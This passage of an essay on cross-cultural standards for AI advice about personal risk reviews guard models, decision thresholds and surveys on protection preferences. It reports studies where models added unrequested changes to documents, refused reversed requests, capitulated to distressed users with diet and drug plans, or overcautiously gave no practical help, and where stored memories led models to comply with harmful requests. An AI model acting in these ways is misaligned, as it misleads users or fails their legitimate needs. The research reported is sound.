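On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms, the best models scored above 98 when everything was in English. When everything was in an African language, the highest score was 80.6, and one large guard model designed to apply custom policies fell from 95.1 to 52.0.

The rules were meant to be the same in both conditions, so the drop shows that the models have trouble with these languages or with the machine translations, not that they have the wrong values. The English scores are encouraging for the local-standard view because they suggest that models can apply a locally grounded rule once someone has written it down. But an American company's model wrote these rules, and native speakers checked samples in only four of the languages.

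In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) relied more directly on local judgement. They worked at the laboratories of Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, and collected prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and a popular online forum. At least two people labelled each prompt that automated screening had selected for review. The researchers then used the data to retrain Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, and called the result TWGuard. On a test with 133 unsafe prompts, the original model missed 58 and TWGuard missed 8. The test also included 532 safe prompts. TWGuard wrongly flagged one of these, while the strongest competing model, the Chinese model Qwen3Guard, wrongly flagged 21, including 18 about politics.

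Those results make a good case for local data. Llama Guard often missed hostility phrased as a gossipy question, a habit of Taiwanese internet slang, and Qwen3Guard blocked political discussion that is ordinary in Taiwan. Chu and colleagues also note that a prompt about same-sex marriage might need different labels in Taiwan and Singapore, even though people speak Mandarin in both. However, the test prompts came from the same pool as the training data, so the score measures how well TWGuard learned its annotators' judgements, not whether most Taiwanese people share them.

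Neither project deals much with personal risk. UbuntuGuard's themes are misinformation, stereotypes, hate speech, public interest and expert advice, though some of its health questions do concern personal risk, such as one about young Nigerian smokers who believe their age protects them. TWGuard uses Llama Guard's categories, which include suicide and self-harm, but the errors that Chu and colleagues analyse involve hate, sex and politics. Both projects also reduce the problem to whether a message is acceptable. A local standard for advising someone who is planning a dangerous climb would have to specify when to warn, when to ask a question and when to stop.

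### Disagreement does not make every side right

Abdullahi and colleagues write that safety is "inherently culturally relative" because societies define harm differently. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies' values differ, and it is plainly true. But it does not imply normative relativism, the claim that each society's values are the right ones for its members. Societies once disagreed about slavery, and nobody should conclude that it was right wherever most people approved of it.

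The English philosopher Bernard Williams also pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that relativists contradict themselves when they conclude, as they often do, that outsiders must never interfere with another society. That rule is meant to apply to everyone, but relativists hold that right and wrong are relative to a society.

Leibo and colleagues answer that their approach is pragmatism, not relativism, because it is meant to let people with different values live together. A defender of local norms can believe that ethics has correct answers and still deny that a foreign company should enforce them, just as someone can think a neighbour is raising his children badly without claiming a right to take over. These replies answer the logical objection, but the appeal to coexistence weakens the case for local standards on personal risk, since a skydiver's jump or a patient's fast seldom threatens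 peace between communities as religious insults can.

Leibo and colleagues go further than they need to when they reject a sharp line between facts and opinions and treat standards of evidence as products of culture. An assistant needs that line when someone's life is at stake. Smoking harms young Nigerians no matter how many of them believe otherwise. Local knowledge can help the assistant explain this persuasively. The question in UbuntuGuard was whether the country needed a campaign to correct the belief.

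### Governments, migrants and unwanted pressure

Governments don't always represent the people they rule. Authorities in parts of Xinjiang, in western China, have forbidden students, teachers and civil servants to fast during Ramadan. An assistant that followed official rules would discourage a healthy Uyghur student from fasting, though her family and religion might expect it. Supporters of local norms can avoid this by relying on communities and experts instead of the state, but then they need a fair way to choose which communities and experts to rely on. Google's project recruited the professionals behind UbuntuGuard, and a telecom company decided what TWGuard should block. Publishing who wrote each standard and letting users challenge it would help, but would not settle who should represent Kenya or Taiwan.

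Many people also belong to more than one society. The United Nations counted about 304 million international migrants in 2024. An Indonesian nurse in Zurich, for example, might have a Swiss husband and write to her assistant in English. Her location, passport and language point to different norms, and her two families may disagree about whether she should fast. Leibo and colleagues would give the assistant more context, which they admit raises privacy concerns. But an assistant with enough context to work out which norms matter to her would not need to guess from her country, and it could have asked her which ones do.

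The most serious objection is that an assistant following local norms may put more pressure on users than they want. This clearly affects people who dissent from their own culture, but a user can also accept most of her community's values and still not want an assistant to keep sending her back to her parents. One reply is that the developer's basic limits would prevent the worst abuses. They would not prevent steady pressure, however, which may break no safety rule. A better reply is to treat local norms as a default that any competent adult can override by saying so. That removes most of the coercion, but because it gives the user the final say, the local-standard view then differs from the user's-values view mainly in how it treats people who have said little about themselves.

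### The three users in Switzerland and Malaysia

In Malaysia, where most people are Muslim, an assistant that followed majority practice would treat the diabetic user's fast as normal. It would discuss meals and medication, mention the exemption for illness, and add that a Muslim who eats in public during the day can be fined. In Switzerland, where few people fast, it would treat the same plan as unusual and press the user harder to give it up, even though the danger could be identical. Most of this difference would disappear if the assistant followed doctors' standards instead, because the international guidelines on diabetes and Ramadan give the same advice in both countries.

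In Switzerland, the assistant would help the skydiver find an experienced teacher and follow the local jumpers' rules. In Malaysia, parachutists have long jumped from the Kuala Lumpur Tower at organised events, so the assistant would direct the skydiver to those and might decline to help with a private jump from another building. Majority opinion on BASE jumping would be of little use to the assistant in either country.

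Since 2013, Swiss law has required doctors to follow a patient's written directive unless they have good reason to doubt that it reflects the patient's free or current wishes. An assistant there would draft a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood and remind her to date and sign it. In Malaysia, relatives often take a large part in medical decisions, so an assistant that followed custom would suggest getting the family's agreement first. However, the Malaysian Medical Council tells doctors in its guidance on consent not to give treatment that a patient has unequivocally refused in writing. An assistant that followed the council would serve a Witness much better if her relatives opposed her refusal.

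## The case for following the user's own values within fixed limits

Supporters of following the user's own values would have the assistant ask a particular Jehovah's Witness in Malaysia what she wants, because it can't learn this from family custom or medical guidance there. Facts and referrals would still depend on where she lives, so the assistant would give her Malaysian phone numbers and information about Malaysian law. A few limits would be the same for everyone. Within those limits, the assistant would follow what she says and shows she values.

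On this view, an assistant can use a user's culture to decide what to ask, but not to assume the answer. If a user in Jakarta says she won't eat or drink until sunset, Ramadan is a likely reason, so it makes sense to ask about it. But like Amina, she may no longer want to fast.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Personalisation within bounds* that training a model on everyone's combined feedback could not represent the full range of users' values, and proposed letting each user shape the model within set limits. A principle for models in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, applies this idea to risk: the model should make clear any risks a person may not have considered "and then respect their choice".

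Assistants don't always follow the user's own values. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which users kept asking Claude whether their spending, dating or substance use was okay. Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do without referring back to their own views about acceptable risk, and many adopted its verdicts as their own standards. Claude was not simply imposing its judgment, since these users had asked for it, but it could have asked them what they were afraid of losing.

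### Four steps

The view needs a procedure that an assistant can follow in an ordinary conversation.

1. Check for immediate danger, a user who is a minor, coercion or impaired judgement. Most messages show no sign of these, and the assistant should move on without an interrogation.
2. State the risk once and accurately, including how uncertain it is. Exaggerating would be a way of steering the user by deception.
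3. Ask the question that would most change the answer, if there is one.
4. Help with the safest version of the plan.

The safest version of a plan has to keep what the user wants from it. For someone determined to swim across a cold lake, that might mean crossing with a friend alongside in a kayak. Swimming along the shore is safer still, but the assistant should offer it as a different plan.

The fixed limits apply mainly at the first step. The assistant does not help with suicide or self-harm, give a child a plan for a dangerous fast, or help one person control another. It also tells everyone the truth about the danger. A developer might add a few details that the assistant withholds whatever the user says, such as the fatal dose of a medicine, because nobody can undo a mistake there.

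Some evidence suggests that knowing more about a user makes advice safer. In *CASTLE* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to students, adding facts about the student raised average safety scores in all 15 risk areas, and scores were highest when the query stated those facts outright. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines real conversations in four Global South countries. It rates responses a second time using what each user had revealed earlier, because the same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another.

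Waiting for users to volunteer the facts doesn't work nearly as well. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) tested prompts that included background users might realistically disclose. The added background made responses slightly safer for highly vulnerable users, but the advice was still less safe for them than it looked in general. Users may not know which facts matter, so the assistant has good reason to ask.

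### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an adult asks how to get through a day without food or water, and says nothing else. The assistant can help, or it can step in by withholding the plan and suggesting a doctor. Let *p* be the chance that the user's choice is not free or not informed. Let *L* be the loss if the assistant fails to step in for such a user, and *C* the cost of stepping in needlessly. Helping has an expected loss of *pL*, and stepping in has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. Stepping in is therefore better when

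*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

All the numbers in this example are invented. If *L* is 90 and *C* is 10, the assistant should step in when *p* is above 10%. With a country label added, *p* might be 6% for a user in Indonesia during Ramadan, because most people who send this message are keeping an ordinary religious fast, and 20% for a user in Finland in November. Based on the label alone, the assistant would help the first user and turn away the second.

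Instead, the assistant could ask how the user feels about eating again after the fast. Suppose that 90% of people whose choice is free and informed give a reassuring answer, and that 20% of the others also do because they are lying, frightened or unaware that they are ill.

| Invented example | User in Indonesia | User in Finland |
|---|---|---|
| *p* before the question | 6% | 20% |
| Best response without asking | Help | Step in |
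| *p* after a reassuring answer | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| *p* after a worrying answer | 34% | 67% |
| Expected loss without asking | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Expected loss after asking | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Value of asking | 3.4 | 3.6 |

In both countries, the assistant should help after a reassuring answer and step in after a worrying one. The answer shifts *p* further than the label did, and it gives the assistant a chance to treat a Finnish Muslim or an Indonesian with an eating disorder as an individual. The question is also almost equally valuable in the two countries. If the time and annoyance of answering amount to a loss of 0.5 for the user, the assistant should ask both users.

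A question is useless if every possible answer would lead to the same response. If the user only wants to skip lunch, *L* might be 4, and the assistant should step in only when *p* is above 71%. Even a worrying answer from the Finnish user leaves *p* below that, so the assistant should help without asking. Each additional question is also less useful, since someone with a rehearsed answer to the first probably has one for the second.

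By the same formula, a warning needs much less justification than a refusal. It prevents less harm, but a well-informed user loses only a few seconds reading it. If *L* were 30 and *C* were 0.5, the assistant should warn whenever *p* is above about 1.6%, as it is for both users.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of reasoning into language models. Before acting, the model estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its decision, and it asks a question only if the improvement is worth more than the user's effort. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses essentially the same test. The tasks in *Value of Information*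 had correct answers, and the researchers set the payoffs themselves, counting a correct diagnosis as worth ten times a correctly guessed animal. Nobody can put so exact a value on a stranger's fast, and a developer's choice of *L* and *C* is itself a judgement about values.

The formula also assigns no loss when a person is hurt by a free and informed choice. A hard paternalist, who thinks an assistant should prevent those injuries too, will reject the calculation whatever numbers go into it.

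### Values that change

Following a user's values seems reckless when those values may change within days, as when someone whose marriage has just ended sincerely says they no longer care whether they survive a climb. How the assistant should respond depends on whether the decision can wait. If the climb is next spring, the assistant can ask how long the person has felt this way, respond to the despair first, and put off discussing the route with little harm. A decision about a blood transfusion in an ambulance can't wait, so if the patient refuses blood, a directive they wrote earlier, when they were calmer, is valuable evidence of what they want.

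Slower changes are harder to handle. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) calls this the anchoring problem. A personal assistant can "drop anchor" by holding users to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever they say now. Lang imagines a user who once wanted to be a vegetarian, asks about eating meat, and rejects the assistant's reminder of that goal. The assistant may have misunderstood the user from the start, or the user may have changed or be making an excuse for giving in. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but a user making an excuse could say either.

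Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the assistant and the user each give their reasons. The assistant may ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained than when it is small and makes obvious sense. It can challenge the user's decision but not veto it.

Asking users to explain a change in their values suits people who want a coach, but it demands too much of a competent adult who only wants help. A recent convert may have no better explanation than that she now believes, and she doesn't owe a chatbot one. The assistant is justified in asking one more question when the change is sudden and towards greater danger, but rarely in questioning a change towards safety, because little is lost by accepting it.

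Models can also give too much weight to what a user said earlier. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive about an employee he had removed. The executive then reversed his position and asked for a letter or announcement reflecting the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced it in 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 produced it in all 45. When Yang made the same requests without the earlier conversation, Claude and the four other retested models complied every time.

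Of the 197 documents the six models delivered, 36% contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies or softer wording. Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people, using scripted responses instead of a live model. After everyone had decided to cancel an investment, 60 of them received a letter that only suspended it. Three-quarters of those 60 sent the letter, including 11 who still said they meant to cancel.

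These were business decisions, but the same mistake could kill a patient. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness refused all blood components last year but now accepts red cells. If the assistant copies the old list into her new directive without telling her, she may sign it without noticing that it still refuses red cells. The assistant should write the directive from her current answers and point out what has changed since the last version.

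### Giving way to a distressed user

An assistant that tries to follow a user's values may also adopt the user's explanation of what is wrong. *Adaptive Capitulation* tested this in March 2026 with three scripted conversations, each repeated 100 times with Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1. In all three, the user says that today felt like dying and that people treat a thirty-year-old as past her prime. Depending on the script, she then asks which luxury item would impress people, where to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery.

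GPT supported the user's proposed solution in an average of 91% of conversations and Grok in 99%, usually while telling her in the same response that it would not fix how she felt. Grok would agree that the world was unkind and then explain how to get what she had asked for. In the weight-loss conversation, it supplied a meal plan and compared the costs of drugs and surgery. Claude never supported the solution in 300 conversations, but it gave no practical help either. When the user asked about a luxury item, it asked an average of four questions in a single response, and sometimes seven.

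The measure is strict because it counts recommending a handbag as a failure, even though adults are entitled to buy a handbag for a bad reason. Three scripts can't show how often models give in during real conversations, and no distressed person took part. Still, the weight-loss responses show two ways a model can fail a despairing user. One model gave her a plan, and another responded to her despair by telling her almost nothing.

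*Adaptive Capitulation* suggests adding one brief cue that leaves room for another explanation of the distress without arguing against the user's goal. Nobody has tested whether this changes what users do. Under the four-step procedure, the assistant should first respond to "I felt like I was dying" by finding out whether the user is in danger. If she isn't, it can explain that appetite suppressants need a doctor's supervision and ask whether she would still want to lose weight if nobody commented on her body. Her answer should shape the help she gets, but it can't change the facts about the drugs, so the assistant can follow her values without accepting everything she believes.

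### Lies and memories

Users can lie about their values as easily as about their nationality. When an adult lies to get help with a risk to themselves, most of the consequences fall on them. But if someone else is dictating the answers, the user may suffer for that person's lie, so the signs of coercion described in the discussion of fasting matter more than a fluent explanation.

Lying also affects the calculation. In the invented example, 20% of people whose choice was not free or informed gave a reassuring answer. If that figure rose above 40%, even a reassuring answer would leave the Finnish user above the 10% threshold. The question would then be useless in Finland, because the assistant would step in whatever the user said, while a reassuring answer in Indonesia would still bring help. When the questions are weak, the assistant's response again depends on the country label. The case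 for the user's-values view therefore depends on the quality of the questions an assistant can ask. Researchers have begun to test the separate issue of how well models infer values from hints.

An assistant with memory could spare users from explaining themselves in every conversation, but the relevant facts are among the most private a person has. A record that a user has lost her faith, or plans to defy her parents, could be dangerous if a relative picks up her phone. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The number of personal details in their messages rose slightly faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, although they did not report sharing more or regretting it more. This exploratory result suggests that people may not notice how much they disclose.

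Memory can also weaken the fixed limits. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless personal memories made several older models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

*Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system for inferring people's motives from their behaviour, calls for explicit consent and user control over what the system collects. A cautious assistant would go further with religion, illness and family conflict: it would ask about them in the conversation, use the answers there, and save them only if the user wanted that. Some users would have to repeat themselves, but that is less harmful than having such personal information exposed.

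### Are the fixed limits a single standard?

Both the fixed limits and the procedure for setting them depend on value judgments. Somebody has to decide that a fatal dose is off limits and a dangerous climb is not, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are contentious. In their scheme, the outermost limits are national or supranational. That would give governments some democratic control, but it could also let a government that bans fasting build its ban into the assistant. A short list that is the same everywhere avoids this problem, but it leaves the list to a company unless people in many countries help to write it.

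The view is therefore closer to the choice-leaning form of the one-standard view than its name suggests. Under both, the assistant checks that a choice is free and informed, then helps. Under the user's-values view, it also considers how much the goal matters to the person, which affects *C*. If *C*, the harm from stepping in needlessly, is 30 instead of 10 for a devout user, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%, and the assistant should help the Finnish user even before she answers the question.

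An atheist who cared as much about a fast as a religious believer does would get the same allowance. That answers Brian Barry's complaint about the Sikh helmet exemption, because the allowance depends on how strong the commitment is, whether or not it is religious. But this approach creates a new unfairness, since people who describe their commitments passionately may get more freedom than people who find it hard to talk about them. Someone with anorexia may also say, sincerely, that fasting matters more than anything else, so the assistant has to look for impaired judgement before it gives weight to how strongly a person feels.

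### A fast, a jump and a refusal of blood

The assistant first checks that the user with insulin-treated diabetes isn't having symptoms of low blood sugar now. It then warns them once, mentions the religious exemption, and asks whether they would break the fast if their blood sugar fell in the afternoon. If they would, it helps them prepare questions about doses for their doctor and plan their meals and blood sugar checks. If they wouldn't, they may still be making an informed choice, but the safest version of the plan is then to speak to a doctor and an imam before Ramadan and avoid spending the afternoons alone.

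A user who returns every day of the month doesn't need the same warning thirty times. The assistant should raise the danger again when something has changed, such as a low reading, a new medicine or a shift working outdoors in the heat. If the user says they want to take the exemption but are afraid of what their family would do, the conversation should turn from fasting safely to that fear.

The most useful things to ask the skydiver are how many jumps they have made and who will teach them. A beginner with 30 skydives may not understand how little time a BASE jumper has to correct a mistake, so the assistant should explain that before planning anything. If they have made several hundred, it can move on to choosing a legal site, perhaps a bridge, where there is no cliff face to hit. It might also ask what attracts them to the sport, because someone who mainly wants to fly may be happy jumping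 from an aeroplane in a wingsuit. If they want to step off a cliff, that alternative won't satisfy them, and the assistant should accept their answer.

The assistant asks the user who wants to refuse blood in writing the usual questions about what they refuse and whether they understand the risk, and mentions the recent change in doctrine if they are a Jehovah's Witness. It also asks whether they would write the same document if nobody else would ever read it, which is the question most likely to change its answer. A firm yes is good evidence that the refusal is their own, and the assistant should draft the document. If they hesitate, it can suggest talking to a doctor alone before signing, and offer to draft whichever version they settle on.

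## Do people in different countries want different amounts of protection?

Asking users how much protection they want takes up their time. An assistant could skip the question if people in the same country mostly wanted the same thing, because the developer could find out what that was and set the assistant to match. The local-standard view depends on this, and it holds only if the differences between countries are large compared with the differences within them. If most of the disagreement is among people in the same country, a national setting will suit many users badly, which favours the user's-values view. If people hardly disagree anywhere, one standard is enough for every country.

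### Different averages, overlapping populations

Suppose researchers could score everyone from 0 to 100 on how much protection they want from an assistant. The table uses invented numbers to compare two pairs of countries. In every country, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of people score within 20 points of their national average.

| Invented example | Small gap | Large gap |
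|---|---|---|
| National averages | 50 and 60 | 30 and 70 |
| Overlap between the two populations | 80% | 32% |
| Share of all variation that lies between the countries | 6% | 50% |
| Average miss with one setting for both countries | 16.5 points | 23.3 points |
| Average miss with a setting for each country | 16.0 points | 16.0 points |

The average miss is how far the assistant's protectiveness setting typically is from what a user wants. When the gap between two countries' averages is small, giving each country its own setting reduces the miss by only half a point, because nearly all the variation is between people in the same country. In that case, about 31% of people in the country with the lower average want more protection than the average person in the other. When the gap is large, national settings reduce the miss by almost a third.

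Small gaps between countries matter more at the extremes. In the first pair, 2.3% of people in one country and 6.7% in the other want a score above 90. A very strict mode would therefore appeal to almost three times the share of people in the second country, though more than nine in ten there would still not want it.

### Opinions about suicide and euthanasia

Interviewers for the World Values Survey (2024) ask people whether suicide can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). These are the unweighted answers from four places. Some rows add up to less than 100% because not everyone answered.

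| Sample | 1 (never) | 2 to 5 | 6 to 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2017 | 39.5% | 40.7% | 18.5% | 3.3 |
| Malaysia, 2018 | 45.5% | 33.1% | 21.4% | 3.2 |
| Taiwan, 2019 | 45.2% | 44.4% | 10.4% | 2.8 |
| Uruguay, 2022 | 54.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 3.2 |

When the World Values Survey asked about suicide, Malaysians were more likely than Americans to answer "never", but also more likely to choose a number in the upper half of the scale. In a randomly chosen pair, the American would be more accepting of suicide 41% of the time and the Malaysian 36% of the time, and otherwise they would give the same answer. Uruguay's sample was the most divided, with the largest share answering "never" and almost a fifth in the upper half. Taiwan's respondents were the least accepting on average, but their mean was only half a point below the American one.

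Other countries are further apart. *Religion and suicide acceptability* (2011), an analysis of 50,547 people in 56 nations, found that religiously committed people were less accepting of suicide, as were people who lived in more religious nations. Views also differ by age within a country. Sanders (2023), in *Should we be worried about a rise in the perceived justifiability*, reports that 16% of the British public called suicide justifiable in 2022, compared with 30% of those born from 1996 onwards.

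National differences over euthanasia are larger. Köneke (2014), in *Trust increases euthanasia acceptance*, analysed answers from 49,114 people in 44 European countries, who rated on the same kind of ten-point scale whether ending the life of an incurably sick person can be justified. The average was 6.79 in Denmark and 1.52 in Kosovo, so a developer who knew only that someone was Danish or Kosovar could make a fairly good guess at their opinion. Knowing that someone was German or British would help very little. The averages were 4.69 in Germany and 5.64 in Britain, but the standard deviation in each country was about 3, so a Briton would be more accepting than a German only about six times in ten.

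Across all 44 countries, about 19% of the variation in answers was between countries and 81% was within them. The 81% is somewhat inflated because people answer a single question carelessly or would answer it differently on another day. If half of the variation within countries were noise, the share between countries would rise to about a third. That is enough to make country a useful clue in some cases, though most of the disagreement would still be between people in the same country.

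Köneke also found that acceptance was higher in countries where more people trusted one another, after accounting for religion and for how much people valued autonomy. One likely reason is that people who distrust others fear that doctors or relatives would abuse a right to die. Low acceptance in a country may therefore reflect fear of other people more than a wish for protection from one's own choices.

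A national setting would also need regular updating, because attitudes change. Tormos (2023) examined 35 affluent countries between 1981 and 2021, and acceptance of euthanasia rose over that period.

Moral opinions are an indirect guide to how much protection people want. Someone may think suicide can be justified and still want a friend to stop them during a crisis. Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) reports that 43% of Australians do not regard gambling as a moral issue. Some of those people may still want a warning before they bet their savings.

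### Approval of government nudges

Surveys about nudges are more relevant, because they ask whether people approve of being steered towards health and safety. *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging* (Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber, 2017) surveyed roughly 1,000 people in each of eight countries about 15 policies, ranging from graphic campaigns against using a phone while driving to a weekly meat-free day in public canteens.

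Majorities approved of most of the policies in nearly every country. Approval was highest in China and South Korea and lowest in Japan, which ranked last on 13 of the 15 policies. Differences between countries accounted for 2.4% of the variation in people's approval of information campaigns, 9.8% for compulsory information such as salt warnings, and 11.8% for default rules, which apply unless a person opts out.

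These shares are small. Even if half the variation within countries were noise, the highest would rise only to about 21%. The shares also suggest that people in different countries agree more about being informed than about being steered. This is some evidence that an honest warning from an assistant would be welcome almost everywhere, and that heavier kinds of protection need more care. However, several of the default rules concerned charity or the environment, so they are weaker evidence about personal risk.

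Small differences between countries can still change which side has the majority. Most people in Australia, Brazil, China and South Africa approved of requiring cinemas to show subliminal advertisements against smoking and overeating, while most in Canada, Japan and Russia did not. A developer who followed majority opinion would let an assistant manipulate users for their own good in Brazil but not in Canada, even though large minorities in both countries disagreed.

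Sunstein and colleagues suspect that trust in government explains some of the national differences. Denmark is an exception, because Danes trust their government but showed relatively little support for nudges in an earlier survey. The researchers also warn that Chinese respondents may have felt pressure to approve of official policies. *Trusting nudges* (Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser, 2018), a later survey of five countries, found that people who trusted public institutions more were more likely to approve of nudges. Attitudes to a government's nudges may therefore not apply to a private company's assistant. A Japanese user who dislikes official health campaigns might welcome the same advice from a chatbot, or might trust a foreign company even less.

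### Who should hear bad news, and who should decide

There is better evidence from medicine on who people think should make a decision. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread, and asked what the doctor should say and who should decide about life support.

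| Share who thought that | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| the doctor should tell the patient that they will probably die | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| the patient should be the main decision-maker about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

The differences are large, and ethnicity predicted people's answers better than income, education or religion did. But it is less clear how much a doctor would gain by acting on these differences. Suppose that people want for themselves what they recommended for this patient. Then a doctor who told every patient about the cancer would go against the wishes of 53% of the Korean Americans, while one who followed each group's majority would tell none of them and go against the wishes of the other 47%.

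A group rule would help more with decisions about life support. Among the Korean Americans, 57% preferred to leave these decisions to the family. A rule of doing so would go against the wishes of the other 43%, compared with 72% if the decisions were left to the patient. This supports the idea that local custom can be a reasonable starting point when a patient can't be asked. When patients can answer, though, asking them would avoid going against the wishes of that 43%.

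Opinions also varied a lot within the groups. Among Korean Americans, 25% of those over 80 thought the doctor should reveal the diagnosis, compared with 52% of younger people. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers were more likely to favour telling the patient (83% compared with 60%), but no more likely to think that the patient should decide. People can evidently adopt one part of a new culture's attitude to illness without adopting the rest.

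Blackhall and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask patients whether they want to hear about their illness and make decisions themselves or leave both to their families. They said they were not proposing separate moral rules for Korean Americans. They also thought that forcing a decision on a patient who doesn't want it could be another form of paternalism. They pointed out that professional custom had changed quickly. In 1961, 90% of American doctors in one survey did not tell patients that they had cancer, and by 1979, 97% did.

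The study sampled older people in one American county, so it can't show what people in Seoul or Mexico City want. *End-of-life care among Koreans in critical care and community-dwelling Korean Americans*, a review, reports that later work on older Korean Americans has mostly found the same preference for indirect communication and family decisions. But those studies also relied on hypothetical cases instead of observing real consultations.

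*Desire for Information and Preference for Participation in Treatment Decisions* reports on people with cancer at one large hospital in India. About 66% wanted to share decisions with their families, 21% wanted to decide alone and 13% wanted to leave the decision to their families. An assistant that assumed either that families decide for the patient or that patients decide alone would be wrong about most of these patients. Asking "who would you like to involve?" would suit all three groups.

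Two larger surveys compared countries directly. *Who Decides* (2018) presented six illnesses, from minor to serious, to about 290 middle-aged city dwellers in each of seven countries: Australia, China, India, Malaysia, South Korea, Thailand and the United States. In all seven, people who wanted a larger part in the decision preferred less family involvement. In five, people who defined themselves more through their relationships preferred more. Scherr, Reifegerste and colleagues (2022), in *Family involvement in medical decision making in Europe and the United States*, found much the same among 2,750 people in Austria, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Both teams warn doctors against relying on stereotypes about East and West, because preferences vary so much within each country.

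That warning is well supported, but national averages may still differ. The same personal traits could predict people's wishes in Thailand and in Australia even if Thais wanted more family involvement overall. The surveys do show that a few facts about a person help predict their wishes in many countries, so an assistant could usefully ask about those facts.

### Guidance when a decision is hard

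People who want to make their own decisions may still want advice. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) compared two kinds of adviser in six experiments with 3,867 participants. Both advisers explained the options and said that neither was objectively better, but one then left the choice to the advisee, while the other recommended an option.

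Participants generally preferred the adviser who made a recommendation. When they compared two doctors side by side, 67.5% chose the one who recommended a treatment. The preference held whether or not they had asked for a recommendation. It also held when both advisers gave extra guidance, such as describing what earlier patients had chosen, though this narrowed the gap in how helpful the two seemed. The researchers had asked 127 doctors beforehand what patients would prefer, and the doctors were split about evenly.

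Kassirer and colleagues call the adviser who makes a recommendation "paternalistic", but that adviser took no option away, and a requested recommendation isn't paternalistic under the definition used here. The results don't support refusals, but they do suggest that an assistant that lists the pros and cons and then says "it's your decision" will disappoint many people who are torn.

In the last experiment, participants chose between two raffles with real prizes. Those who found the choice difficult rated the adviser who made a recommendation more highly, but this preference weakened and sometimes reversed among those who found it easy. This difference matters for risky choices. A patient who can't decide whether to fast may want to hear the assistant's suggestion. A skydiver who settled on BASE jumping years ago probably wouldn't welcome a recommendation not to jump, even a sensible one.

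The experiments did not compare countries or use AI advisers, and most involved imagined decisions. Still, how hard someone finds a decision can change from week to week, so a setting based on country could not account for it.

### Making rules for people unlike oneself

Developers set rules for users whose lives may be very different from their own. *Far from free* (Brütt and Ernst, 2025), an experiment with 600 American adults, found no sign that such differences make people stricter.

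Each participant could restrict another person's choice between a smaller payment now and a larger one in six months. Participants could also send a message or recommend against an option, so they could express an opinion without removing an option. They first named the four characteristics most central to their identity, such as religion, politics or education, and then made decisions for one person among the 10% most similar to them on those characteristics and one among the 10% least similar.

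On average, participants removed 24% of the options, and they were about equally restrictive with a similar person and a dissimilar one. But they relied about twice as heavily on what they believed the person would choose when that person was similar. With a dissimilar person, their own patience had more influence, and they were less likely to think their restrictions would make the person better off.

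Brütt and Ernst overstate this a little when they summarise it as people imposing their own views on those who are distant from them. Even when the other person was distant, participants' beliefs about that person mattered more than their own preferences, and the effect of those preferences was only borderline significant. The researchers also had not preregistered the analysis that separated the two motives.

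The average hid some differences between participants. One group of 115 restricted nobody, and non-religious people and political independents were overrepresented in it. Another group of 127 restricted people a lot, especially people unlike themselves, and it contained more Christians. Who is on a team that writes rules could therefore affect how strict the rules are for outsiders.

Everyone in the experiment was American, and the stakes were at most £15, so the results only suggest what might happen when a developer in San Francisco sets rules for Indonesia. If the pattern carries over, the developer's rules may be no stricter for Indonesians than for Californians, but they will suit Indonesians less well. For instance, a developer who thinks fasting is pointless may give little weight to what a user would lose by giving it up. An audit that only counted refusals in each country would not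 detect this problem. Collecting evidence about what distant users want would address it more directly.

### What users say they want from AI

Several large projects have collected people's preferences about AI responses, but none of them was designed to study risks to oneself.

In 2024, Hannah Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. The models' rankings depended partly on who rated them and on the topic of conversation. Participants also rated how much various qualities, including safety, mattered to them. But people could rate safety as important because they wanted to be protected or because they wanted to stop others from doing harm, and a single rating doesn't show which. Most countries' samples were also too small to give reliable national averages.

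Meta's 2025 Community Alignment project is better suited to comparing countries. Its researchers surveyed 15,000 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, then collected almost 200,000 comparisons between responses. They found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models, which supports giving users a wider range of responses. The findings don't show whether preferences differ mainly between countries or within them, and the project focused on value differences, such as traditional versus secular, that are much broader than attitudes to danger.

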